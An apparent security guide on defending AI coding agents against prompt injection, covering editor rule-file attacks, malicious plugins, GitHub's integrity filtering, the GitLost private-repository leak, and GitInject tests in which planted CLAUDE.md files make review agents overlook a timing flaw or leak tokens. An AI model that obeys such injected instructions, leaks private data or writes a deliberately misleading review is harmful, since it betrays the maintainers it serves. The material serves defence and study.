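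A sandbox's network limit suits this attack better, because it should block both the download and the connection back to the attacker. But it works only if the command stays inside the sandbox. The agent had already followed the repository's advice to get past one error, so it might well respond to a blocked connection by asking to rerun the step outside the sandbox. Someone would then have to decide whether to approve the same uninformative command.

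0DIN also tells developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever the agent recommends.

### AIShellJack and what has changed since

The best-known attack figures for coding editors come from *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tested editors with no approval step. The researchers built a test framework called AIShellJack and ran it against GitHub Copilot and Cursor, using models such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They released the study in September 2025 and revised it in 2026.

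The researchers took coding-rule files, which developers download to tell an agent what coding style to follow, and added a hidden request to run a command. They wrote 314 of these requests, covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. The attacks succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time, depending on the editor and model.

The researchers switched on the setting that lets the editor execute commands without asking so that they could run so many tests. They argue that many developers do the same, and Anthropic's later figures on bypass mode support this. The 84% therefore applies to a 2025 model running commands without approval, not to one supervised by a developer who was reading the prompts. Some of the test commands, such as listing environment variables, also did little harm in themselves, although an attacker would want that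 list.

Both the models and the default settings have changed since then. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested newer agents for Anthropic with 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models with the classifier on. With permissions bypassed and no extra safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%. In this test, almost all of the resistance came from the models, so the classifier could add very little protection.

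With Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, so the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that got past the model. These results are weak grounds for ranking the two products because Anthropic paid for the comparison, the test used a browser connection built for the purpose, and OpenAI had released a newer reviewer by the time the results came out.

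The two studies used different attacks, tools and measures of success, so their results don't show a fall from 84% to zero. The newer attacks were also fixed in advance, which can make a defence look stronger than it is, as the adaptive test that Willison cites showed.

### Plugins run with the developer's access

Plugins add commands, scripts and MCP servers to an agent, usually after a single click. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that nothing in a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox and that every component inherits all the user's permissions. A skill (a packaged set of instructions for the agent) may call a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, even though the user approved only the installation. Red Hat also found that reinstalling a plugin fetches the current contents of its repository, so one bad commit reaches everyone who installs afterwards.

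The standard remedy is pinning, which ties a plugin to the exact version that someone reviewed. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed a flaw in how four major agents handled pins. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked that the code they received matched it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report a correct installation. Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin without the user doing anything.

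According to Trent, Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR went public, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of patching it. Verified pinning guarantees only that the code is the version someone chose, so it can't make up for a careless review of that version.

It is hard to say how many plugins are malicious, partly because studies count different things. Trent cites the security company Snyk, which found at least one critical problem in 13.4% of the skills it examined, but that figure includes mistakes such as exposed secrets. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or fewer than two per thousand, and one attacker was behind more than half of them. A random skill is therefore much more likely to contain a careless mistake than to be malicious, though either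 can expose a developer's keys.

Uninstalling a malicious package may not remove the entries it added to an agent's settings. Trent describes malware that added itself to Claude Code's settings so that it ran at the start of every session.

### A permission policy for one developer

Suppose the maintainer wants to run an agent on a laptop to fix the time-zone bug, and the laptop also holds the library's publishing token and the website's cloud login. Under the policy below, the whole harness runs in a container that holds the repository and very little else. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer container setups with a firewall, so much of the work is already done.

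| Action | Rule | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit the library's code | Allow | Give the container this repository and no other personal files |
| Run the tests and the code formatter | Allow | Let them run inside the container |
| Install dependencies the project already lists | Allow | Open the firewall to the package registry |
| Add a dependency or contact a new host | Ask | Keep other destinations closed until the maintainer adds them |
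| Use SSH keys, cloud logins or the publishing token | Prevent | Leave them outside the container |
| Push, publish or deploy | Prevent | Do these by hand outside the container, and add deny rules as a backup |
| Install or update a plugin | Ask | Turn off automatic updates and read the change first |
| Run any other command | Classifier | Save standing approvals only for narrow, harmless commands |

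The harness's login to the model has to stay in the container, where a malicious project could steal it. A separate key with a low spending limit would reduce the damage. The firewall must also allow the model provider's address, so the maintainer should assume that anything in the container could leak. OpenAI has a similar network policy for its own use of Codex, which allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

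An agent is safer to run in a fresh container with no credentials when the maintainer doesn't know the repository, and the container's network access should stay off until someone has read the setup scripts.

A developer who doesn't want a container can get part of this protection from the shell sandbox. In Claude Code, that means turning the sandbox on, preventing commands from being rerun outside it, setting Claude Code to refuse to start without it, and denying access to the folders that hold keys. Plugins and local MCP servers will still run with full access, so the developer should install very few of them.

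The policy is less convenient for the maintainer, mainly because they have to set it up and push by hand. But the agent can do most of the work on this bug without asking for approval, and the remaining prompts are about things a person can judge, such as whether the library needs another dependency. The rules won't stop the agent from changing the time-zone test to expect the wrong day, because editing tests is part of its job. The maintainer has to catch that by reading the changes before pushing them.

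## Letting an agent work from an issue tracker

In an editor, an agent mostly reads what its user points it at. Once connected to an issue tracker, it can read whatever people post there, and anyone with a GitHub account can post to the time-zone library's tracker. The maintainers have to decide which event starts the agent, who may cause that event, which text the agent sees, which other projects it can read, and where it may reply.

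GitHub Agentic Workflows has settings for all five. A team describes the task in a Markdown file with the settings at the top, and GitHub's compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow. GitHub (2026) released the system as a public preview in June and lists issue triage first among its uses.

### Which event starts the agent, and who can cause it

An agent that starts whenever someone opens an issue can sort reports before a maintainer looks at them. This setup also lets any stranger start a run, and each run uses computing time and model tokens, as GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance points out.

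When an agent starts only after an issue is assigned or labeled, someone with access to the project normally has to act first, because strangers can't assign or label issues in someone else's project. An easily missed exception is an issue template that adds the label or assignee automatically, which lets a stranger start the agent by filling in the template.

A mention or slash command in a comment is convenient during a discussion, but anyone can comment on most public issues. The `on.roles` setting, which GitHub simplified in April (*Weekly Update*, 2026), can limit a workflow to people with write access.

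A label is usually the best trigger for an agent that writes fixes. A maintainer has a reason to read the issue before applying the label, and the same label can let the issue through GitHub's content filter. Restricting who can start a run does not make the issue's text safe, though, because a trusted maintainer can still assign the agent an issue that a stranger wrote.

### Five levels of trust

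GitHub's content filter, called integrity filtering, uses a gateway between the agent and GitHub. The gateway rates each item that a tool call returns and removes anything below the workflow's minimum level before the model receives it. The rating depends on who wrote the item and whether a maintainer has endorsed it, not on its wording. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains that maintainers who filter by wording must keep adjusting the filter because attackers can rephrase a malicious instruction or split it across several fields.

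| Level | What qualifies | Suggested use as a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them | Reviewing or changing code |
| `approved` | Content from owners, members and collaborators; pull requests that don't come from forks; everything in a private repository; trusted bots and users | Documentation and most other tasks |
| `unapproved` | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors | Community triage |
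| `none` | Content from people with no history in the project | Spam detection, with a person reviewing the output |
| `blocked` | Content from users the team has blocked | Not available as a minimum, because the agent never sees it |

A team sets the minimum with one line in the workflow's settings. If the team omits it, GitHub applies `approved` to public repositories and no filter to private ones, as GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) announced in March.

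The suggested minimum level for triage is `none`, because the labeller has to receive reports from ordinary users. Someone who has used the time-zone library for years but never contributed to it has no recorded association with the project, so their bug report rates `none`, and an agent set to `unapproved` would not receive it. At `none`, the filter removes only blocked users, so the labeller's safety has to come from other limits, such as a fixed list of labels and no access to secrets.

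The gateway logs every item it removes, with the author and the reason. GitHub Next suggests starting at `approved`, reading those logs, and adjusting the level if the agent is missing things it needs.

### Overrides and the order in which they apply

A team can change the rating of individual items without changing the minimum. The GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* sets out the order. The gateway works out a starting level from GitHub's own records, then applies the first of these rules that matches:

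1. If the author is on the blocked list, the item is `blocked`, and nothing can restore it.
2. If the item has a refusal label, its level becomes `none`, even if the author is trusted.
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the level rises to at least `approved`.
4. If the item has an approval label, the level rises to at least `approved`.
5. Otherwise, the starting level stands.

Because the wording is "at least", merged work keeps its higher level. The gateway applies these rules before it compares the result with the minimum. A security team can keep the lists in organisation-wide variables, which GitHub adds to each workflow's own lists.

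Maintainers can also vouch for an item with an emoji reaction, which is especially useful for comments because they can't carry labels. According to GitHub, this feature is off unless a team enables it. Once enabled, its default settings let a thumbs-up or heart from someone rated `approved` or higher raise the item to `approved`, and a thumbs-down or confused face lower it to `none`. GitHub Next says that a disapproval overrides endorsements, approval labels and trusted authors, and that a block overrides everything. The specification's own list of what overrides what omits reactions, so a team that uses both reactions and refusal labels should test an item that has both.

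### A stranger's issue, before and after the label

Suppose the time-zone library keeps the minimum at `approved`, uses `agent-ready` as its approval label, and configures the fixing agent to start when someone adds that label.

A user who has never contributed to a library reports that one of its functions prints the wrong day. The issue starts with an integrity level of `none`. If the library's documentation agent lists open issues that night, the gateway removes this one from the results and records that its integrity was lower than the agent requires.

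The next morning, a maintainer reads the issue and adds `agent-ready`. This starts the fixing agent, which requests the issue by number. The gateway finds the approval label and no block or refusal label, so it raises the issue from `none` to `approved`, and the agent can read it. If another stranger replies with a "workaround" script, that comment has its own rating of `none` and stays hidden, because the label promotes only the issue. If a second maintainer becomes suspicious and adds a refusal label, the issue drops back to `none`, and the agent's next request for it returns nothing. Text the agent has already read stays in its context, so the maintainer should also cancel the run.

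The `agent-ready` label is only as reliable as the maintainer's check, which should cover the issue's raw text, including any hidden HTML comments. A reporter can normally edit an issue after it has been labelled, and GitHub's published order of rules doesn't account for later edits. The issue labeller must not be able to add `agent-ready`, because an instruction injected into an issue could then get that issue approved.

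The workflow can also bypass the filter by accident if it inserts issue text directly into the prompt, because the gateway checks only what tool calls return. This is another reason to follow Wang and colleagues' advice to pass only the issue number. Setup steps that run before the agent have a simpler filter, which applies the minimum level but ignores labels and blocked users, so it would still remove the time-zone issue after the maintainer had approved it.

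### Reading other projects and replying

By default, the agent can read the current repository and all public ones. GitHub requires an extra credential, such as a personal access token, before the agent can read other private repositories. The `allowed-repos` setting can limit the agent to the current repository or a named list. Without it, the agent can read everything the token allows. A token added so the agent could check one shared library may therefore give the agent access to every private project in the organisation.

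GitHub's *MCP Gateway* can also limit how often an agent calls a tool in one session. An agent fixing one bug could be allowed to read only one issue, which would stop it from browsing the rest of the tracker for context or following a link to a malicious issue.

Before an agent can write back to GitHub, the team must declare each kind of change it may make, such as adding a comment or opening a pull request. GitHub blocks anything else. The agent's job is normally read-only, and a separate job makes the declared changes (a staged write). In July, GitHub began requiring more information by default when an agent closes an issue or assigns it to another agent, to reduce unintended changes.

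An agent with permission to comment can choose most of what it writes. On a public issue, it can disclose anything it has read, so maintainers need to consider which projects it can read together with where it can reply.

### The information-flow model beneath the filter

Integrity filtering is one half of an older security model, decentralised information flow control, which gives every agent and every piece of data a set of secrecy tags and a set of integrity tags. The secrecy tags on a piece of data record where it came from, such as a particular private repository, and the integrity tags record how trustworthy it is. An agent's secrecy tags show what it is cleared to read, and its integrity tags set the minimum trustworthiness it accepts.

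GitHub Next writes the rules as comparisons between sets, where S stands for secrecy, I for integrity, and ⊆ for "is contained in or equal to". The system permits an action only when both conditions in its row hold.

| Action | Secrecy condition | Integrity condition |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads an item | S(item) ⊆ S(agent) | I(agent) ⊆ I(item) |
| Agent writes to a destination | S(agent) ⊆ S(destination) | I(destination) ⊆ I(agent) |

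The read rule lets an agent read an item only if the agent is cleared for it and the item meets the agent's minimum trust level. Merged code meets a minimum of `approved` because it has all the tags that approved content has.

Under the write rule, an agent can write only to a destination that is cleared for everything the agent may have read and that doesn't require more trust than the agent has. Suppose an agent is cleared to read a private repository called `payroll`. Its secrecy set contains the tag for `payroll`, while a public issue has an empty secrecy set. The agent's set isn't contained in the empty one, so the agent can't comment on the public issue. This applies even to harmless comments, because the rule doesn't depend on what the comment says.

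A component called a guard attaches the tags and must account for how the data source works, for example by treating a collaborator's comment as approved. A separate monitor only compares the sets. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* argues that this approach gives deterministic guarantees and needs less human intervention. That is an advantage over a classifier, provided the guard attaches the right tags.

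The integrity and secrecy halves of the model protect against different things. An owner's private design notes have high integrity because of who wrote them, so an integrity filter lets the agent read them, even though the team may not want them published. The notes can then leak without an attacker if a maintainer asks the agent to explain a bug on a public issue and the agent quotes them. In its account of the filter, GitHub Next acknowledged that the system tracked secrecy but did not yet enforce it, and so could not prevent leaks between repositories.

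### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma Security's research arm, Noma Labs, published an attack called GitLost that exploited this kind of leak. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data*, the workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body, could add a comment, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

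The researchers wrote a public issue that looked like a follow-up from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. It included a question about the README file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub Copilot had refused the same instruction when it appeared alone, but complied once the researchers put the word "Additionally" in front of it. Noma explains that the model then treated the instruction as a continuation of its existing task.

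Noma ran the demonstration on its own repositories, and it is unclear whether the default filter was active or, if it was, how the issue got past it. An issue posted from a member's account would have been rated `approved`. The workflow might also have set a lower minimum or placed the issue text directly in the prompt. The claim that an attacker only had to open an issue "and wait" holds only if a person or automation then assigns the issue.

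Several outlets, including SecurityWeek in *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, treated GitLost as a flaw in GitHub's product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) instead attributed the leak to a workflow with too many permissions, combined with a model safeguard that the researchers could get past with careful wording.

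There is a strong case that this was a misconfiguration, since an agent can't read other private repositories until someone gives it a credential for them. But the product made that mistake unusually damaging. A single broad token gave access to every repository it covered, and nothing checked whether private content was about to enter a public comment. The workflow had all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, and GitHub's separate job for writes didn't help because adding a comment was a permitted action. The misconfiguration and the product's design were each partly to blame, and a team should restrict its token without waiting for GitHub to change the product.

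Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub did not respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site, and had not added Noma's proposed warning about sharing keys between repositories to its documentation.

### What GitHub has enforced since

The same article says GitLost has no code fix. That may be true of the model's tendency to follow injected instructions, but GitHub can block the route to the private data and has now largely done so. By 12 July, its gateway limited an agent's reads to public repositories by default when the workflow ran in a public repository. Release notes for version 0.82.9, a pre-release dated 13 July, report a fix that applies the same restriction to GitHub's command-line tool. A workflow set up like Noma's should therefore fail to fetch the private README, whatever instructions the issue contains.

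GitLost does not appear in the notes. GitHub's specification also defined the restriction before the compiler fully supported it, so the work may have begun before Noma went public.

Teams can turn the protection off. A change GitHub merged on 12 July lets a workflow allow all private-to-public flows, or exempt named servers from a separate check on the visibility of the places they write to. The compiler's strict mode rejects the first option but accepts the second. Anyone reviewing a workflow should look for the `private-to-public-flows` setting and check that the installed version is recent enough to have the defaults.

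This only partly enforces secrecy, because it separates private from public but doesn't protect confidential projects from one another. When a workflow may read all repositories, the write rule that GitHub derives for other servers accepts every write. An agent in a private repository could apparently still copy a security team's notes into a private project that the whole company can read. Listing the permitted repositories by name tightens the write rule and limits where the agent can read.

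GitHub (2025) has offered a narrower protection since August 2025 by scanning its MCP server's tool calls on public repositories for credentials. The scan can block a recognisable API key, but it would let through an ordinary README or a customer's name.

### Jira, Linear, GitLab and customer tickets

GitHub's trust levels come from its own records of who belongs to a project, so they don't transfer automatically to Jira, Linear or GitLab. GitHub Next names Jira as a source that would need a new guard, and the published filter settings apply only to the GitHub MCP server. A workflow with a minimum trust level of `approved` may therefore hide a stranger's GitHub issue from the agent but still show it every comment on a Jira ticket fetched through another server.

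A team using one of these trackers has to make the same five choices, using the tracker's permissions and the agent's harness. A sensible arrangement gives the agent its own account, limited to one project, and uses a status or label that only staff can set to start the run. Who starts the run can also matter. In GitLab, when a maintainer starts a pipeline on an outsider's issue, the job token gives the agent a maintainer's access while it reads the outsider's text.

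Customer-submitted tickets need care because they look internal. A customer describes a fault in a web form or an email, a support worker or an integration copies it into the engineering tracker, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The ticket's listed author may then be an employee or a bot rather than the customer. Filtering by author fails here, including on GitHub, where everything in a private repository is rated `approved`.

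An agent that reads outsiders' tickets for a member of staff can be tricked into leaking private data. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack on GitHub's MCP server, as BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) reports. A malicious public issue could make a user's own assistant leak data from private repositories if the user simply asked it to look at the issues. A developer handling a customer's ticket is in much the same position, and often has access to more systems than a CI job. BeyondMachines recommends limiting the assistant to the repositories it needs for the task.

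The most reliable precaution is for a staff member to describe the bug briefly in their own words and give the agent only that description. This takes a few minutes per ticket and loses some detail. If there are too many tickets for that, a reader that has no power to act, like the one in *L3M*, can read them instead, though this works better for sorting tickets than for fixing bugs.

Customers also put private information in tickets, including names, log files and sometimes passwords. Even with no attacker involved, an agent trying to reproduce a fault might copy a customer's log into a test file and open a public pull request. Support trackers often have both internal notes and replies that the customer can see, so an agent could also send internal details to the customer by writing in the wrong field. The agent's account should be able to write only internal notes, and a person should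 send anything that goes outside the organization.

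## Letting an agent review outside contributions in CI

An issue from a stranger contains only text, but a pull request also contains files, which the review job may run or load as instructions. Suppose the person who reported the time-zone bug fixes it in a fork and opens a pull request, and the maintainers want an agent to comment on the change before they look at it. They must first choose between two triggers with confusingly similar names.

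### What each trigger gives to a fork

The `pull_request` and `pull_request_target` events both fire when someone opens or updates a pull request. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that they differ in whose version of the workflow runs and what the job can access.

| For a pull request from a fork | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The merge commit (the project with the contribution provisionally merged in) | The project's default branch |
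| Code the checkout step copies by default | The merge commit | The default branch |
| Repository token | Read-only | Can have write access |
| Other secrets | None | Repository and organisation secrets |

By default, a `pull_request` workflow runs an outside contributor's code with almost no access, while a `pull_request_target` workflow has access to the project's secrets but runs only the project's own code. Both defaults are reasonable, but maintainers sometimes want to run a contributor's code with secrets, often because the tests need a password for a private package registry. If a maintainer chooses `pull_request_target` and sets the checkout step to fetch the contributor's version, the next build or test command runs that code with the project's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and GitHub blames it for several supply-chain compromises.

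GitHub (2026) made this mistake harder to make in June by releasing version 7 of its checkout action, which refuses to fetch a fork's pull-request code in a `pull_request_target` job. GitHub scheduled the same change for older supported versions in July, although maintainers have to upgrade workflows pinned to an exact version themselves. The check doesn't cover code that a script fetches with Git directly, or jobs that start from a comment. A maintainer can also turn it off with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` setting.

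According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), public repositories will block the `pull_request_target` event from 2 December 2026, a month later than first planned, unless a policy explicitly allows it. The policy can name particular workflow files. Private repositories aren't affected.

Teams that keep using `pull_request_target` should also review any secrets they restrict to particular branches. Under the changes in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), GitHub checks those restrictions against the default branch when the event triggers a job. A secret restricted to the main branch would therefore appear to be available to the job, even if a stranger's pull request started the run.

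### Why the usual advice covers less for an agent

The standard advice is to use `pull_request` where possible and never to run outside code in a job that has access to secrets. Both rules are harder to follow when an agent reviews the contribution.

A test suite can often run without secrets, but an agent needs a key to call its model and usually needs write access to post a review. Under `pull_request`, a contribution from a fork normally gets neither, so maintainers who want automatic reviews of outside work have a strong reason to choose the riskier trigger. Isbarov and colleagues call it the natural configuration for such reviews, and they switched Google's published Gemini workflow to it so their tests could reach the model.

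The rule against executing outside code also works only if reading the code is harmless. GitHub tells maintainers to make sure privileged jobs only inspect a contributor's files as data. That is safe for a script that counts changed lines, because the files can't change what the script does next. But a reviewing agent that runs nothing from the fork can still follow a malicious instruction in a file it reads.

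GitHub Security Lab describes splitting the work between two workflows. The first builds the contribution under `pull_request`, without secrets, and saves the results. The second then runs with write access and posts the results as a comment. This works well for a test report, provided the second workflow treats the saved files as untrusted. An agent is harder to place because it belongs with the untrusted code but needs a key. Unless something outside the first workflow holds the key for it, the team ends up running the agent in the second workflow, alongside the secrets.

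If a review agent runs with privileged access, the workflow can at least check out the default branch and give the agent the contribution as a diff. This keeps the contributor's files out of the folder where the harness looks for instructions. The agent still reads text from a stranger, so its tools and credentials still need limits.

### How an unmerged file becomes the owners' guidance

Config-file injection works under `pull_request` because the merge commit includes any instruction file the contributor has added or edited. Google's Gemini CLI treats GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, Codex searches the folders for AGENTS.md, and Claude Code Action directs the model to always read and follow CLAUDE.md. The workflow inserts the pull request's description into the task prompt, and the model may refuse a suspicious request there. But the agent treats the instruction file as if it came from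 the repository's owners, even though nobody has approved or merged it.

Isbarov and colleagues argue that this weakness will last, because a project's genuine conventions have to reach the agent through some channel it obeys. This is why vendors can't simply tell models to distrust instruction files, but it doesn't require the harness to accept those files from a fork. A harness could load the default branch's copy and treat the contributor's version as part of the change under review. The drawback would be small, since it means only that the agent would use the old guidance to review a pull request that updates it.

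GitHub's new checkout rule blocks the usual way for an outside contributor's instruction files to reach a review agent in `pull_request_target` jobs. The rule doesn't change the ordinary `pull_request` event, so an agent running there can still load those files.

### What GitInject tested

Isbarov and colleagues released their test framework, GitInject, in June 2026 and later revised the study. For each run, the framework creates a temporary public repository, installs a working review or triage workflow, and submits a malicious issue or pull request. It then waits for the job to finish, checks the outcome and deletes the repository. Live runs include details that three simulated benchmarks largely missed, such as where the runner stores its token.

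The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each attack five times per model. In 15 of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow, the attack succeeded with at least one model. Each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity.

Some of the attacks tried to make the agent find a credential on the runner and post it in a public comment. Others tried to corrupt the review itself. In one of these, the pull request added a security module whose token comparisons leaked information through their timing. An accompanying CLAUDE.md contained an instruction not to flag such comparisons because a separate team supposedly reviewed them. Claude's review described the comparisons as appropriate and raised only unrelated points. Without the file, Claude found the flaw. This attack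 is hard to catch because the agent runs no unusual commands and accesses no secrets, so the only sign is the flaw's absence from the review.

The table counts the attacks that succeeded by each route.

| Model | Through issue or pull-request text | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
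| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused everything that arrived as ordinary text, but four of those six followed both instruction files. The wording of the attacks doesn't seem to explain the difference. The researchers had a model rewrite two of the attacks ten ways each and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version worked when it was in an instruction file and failed when it was in the description.

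Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both, so newer models don't always resist them.

The table leaves out an attack on the project's budget, which worked against all four providers' agents. The attacker fills the pull request description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asks for a very long answer. With Claude Opus 4.7, each attempt cost the project $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. A hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111, which is annoying for a small project but not disastrous.

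### Results on GitLab and Hugging Face

The researchers also adapted two of the Claude attacks, one on the review and one on a token, to GitLab and to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Both attacks worked in all five runs on all three platforms when delivered through CLAUDE.md, but failed every time on GitHub and GitLab when delivered through the pull request's description.

On Hugging Face, by contrast, the description alone was enough to steal the token in all five runs and to corrupt the review in one. The researchers suspect that the agent gives the description and the instruction file the same authority, but they didn't inspect the agent closely enough to confirm this. They also wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results don't cover GitLab's own agent product.

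### How far the results carry

Because there were only five runs each, the study's 95% intervals are wide. An attack that failed in every run could still work up to 43% of the time, and one that succeeded in every run could work as little as 57% of the time. The models tested are no longer their makers' newest. The researchers told GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the flaws before publishing, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

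The Claude and Codex reviewers ran under the `pull_request` trigger. GitHub's usual restrictions on that trigger would leave a fork's job without a model key or permission to comment, so the results probably apply best to projects that have found another way to give the reviewer both.

Such details can determine whether an attack works. In one attack that the researchers dropped, they hid instructions in a failing test's error message, which an agent for repairing CI failures would read in the logs. The attack moved a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the attack came from an outside fork, the workflow never started because GitHub omitted the pull-request data that the workflow checked for.

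A model also graded whether each review had missed the planted flaw, although the researchers checked every verdict they reported.

### What each defence stopped and what it cost

To test the defences, Isbarov and colleagues used five ordinary review tasks, such as finding vulnerable code or missing tests, and the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests.

| Defence | Useful tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | What still worked |
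|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
| Don't keep the checkout credential | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Corrupting reviews, stealing the Gemini key, running up costs |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Corrupting reviews, running up costs |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks through the description, running up costs |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything except automatic merging |
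| Refuse outside authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |
| The first three controls together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | Corrupting a review through the description, running up costs |
| Those three, and refuse outside authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |

The first control is one line in the workflow, `persist-credentials: false`, which stops the checkout step from leaving the repository token on disk. It had no downside in the tests, and the researchers recommend it for every repository, with or without an agent. It doesn't protect the model key, which the attack on Gemini took from the memory of a running process.

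Restricting tools removes the shell commands an agent could use to search the runner for credentials. This stopped every theft in the set, including the theft of the Gemini key, but it also stopped the one useful task that needed a shell. It can't prevent a corrupted review, because the agent can overlook a flaw without using any tools.

Removing Markdown files is effective, but it stops the agent from reviewing documentation properly, and attackers may find other files to use. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers didn't test either as an attack route. Vendors keep adding to the files their harnesses trust, so a list of blocked files can go out of date with the next release. Taking all the trusted files from the default branch would be more durable.

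Together, the three controls cut the successful attacks from nine to two, but the agent completed one fewer useful task. Isbarov and colleagues recommend this combination as the baseline for fully automatic review of outside contributions. It would be a sensible starting point for the time-zone library. A stranger could still waste a dollar of the project's money or persuade the agent to praise a bad fix, so the maintainers shouldn't treat a favourable review as evidence that a contribution is safe.

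The counts don't measure real-world risk. An attacker who knows about the controls would choose one of the two attacks that still work, so two out of nine doesn't mean that 22% of attacks would succeed.

### Refusing to review outside authors

An author filter runs the agent only for people on a trusted list or with a recognised role in the project. No attacks in the table succeeded against it because all nine came from people outside the list. With the filter alone, the agent completed four useful tasks, one more than with the full combination. The other controls still matter, even though they seem to add nothing on this set of attacks, because the filter doesn't stop a malicious instruction file that someone has already merged or an attacker who has taken over a trusted contributor's account.

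The filter also has a bigger drawback than the table suggests. If the maintainers installed the agent to help with contributions from strangers, a filter that excludes strangers removes most of the agent's value. The filter makes more sense for a company with few outside contributors, or as a way to offer regular contributors more automation than newcomers.

The same filter also works for agents triggered by comments. One of the tested workflows ran Cline, an open-source coding agent, whenever anyone mentioned it in an issue comment. A stranger could open an issue that got the agent to publicly list the owner's private repositories. Letting only project members trigger the agent would have prevented this, and anyone could still have opened issues.

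A maintainer can write the filter as a condition in the workflow, a guard that Wang and colleagues accept as effective. Administrators can also set it at a higher level. In June, GitHub (2026) described rules that control who may trigger workflows, by user, role or app, and which events may start them. With these rules, a contributor can have permission to write code but not to run CI. An organisation can also ban `pull_request_target` everywhere, instead of relying on each project to avoid it.

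### Approving each run

A project can instead require a maintainer to approve each outside contributor's run before any job starts. If the maintainer says no, the agent never runs, so it can't leak a credential, write a misleading review or spend money. This is the only control here that stops all the attacks without permanently shutting out strangers.

The protection ends once the maintainer approves the run. Approval doesn't clean the contribution or reduce what the agent can reach, so an approved run has the same exposure as an automatic one. Isbarov and colleagues left approval out of their defence table for this reason, treating it as a different kind of service. The value of approval depends on what the maintainer checks in the few minutes before giving it.

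A maintainer used to ordinary CI will probably look for changes to workflows and build scripts. With an agent, they also need to check for new or edited instruction files, hidden text in the description and anything else the harness loads. For the time-zone fix, a change to CLAUDE.md should be an immediate reason to refuse, since correcting a date doesn't require new guidance for agents. The credential and tool limits should stay in place after approval, because a tired maintainer will eventually miss something.

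Approval may also cover fewer runs than a team expects. GitHub lists its approval policies for forks among the protections on `pull_request`. *Security Update*, from the infrastructure company Cloud Posse, warns that it is easy to assume they also cover the privileged `pull_request_target` event. Cloud Posse had long required approval for workflows started by pull requests, but it still had to remove one that built previews of its docs after a researcher, Aviv Donenfeld, reported that it used `pull_request_target`. The company found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

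GitHub now also pauses workflow runs it considers suspicious in public repositories until someone with write access approves them, according to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub blocca Actions sospette con nuovo sistema di approvazione manuale*. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* notes that this is separate from the checkout change. A run that GitHub doesn't hold may still be dangerous. GitHub hasn't published its criteria, so a team can't know whether a plain-English instruction in a Markdown file would trigger a hold.

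### When a dependency writes the instruction file

An instruction file can reach an agent without appearing in the pull request. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's red team wrote a malicious Go library and added it to a small project. A developer then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. When the project's code ran, the library detected that it was inside a Codex environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md.

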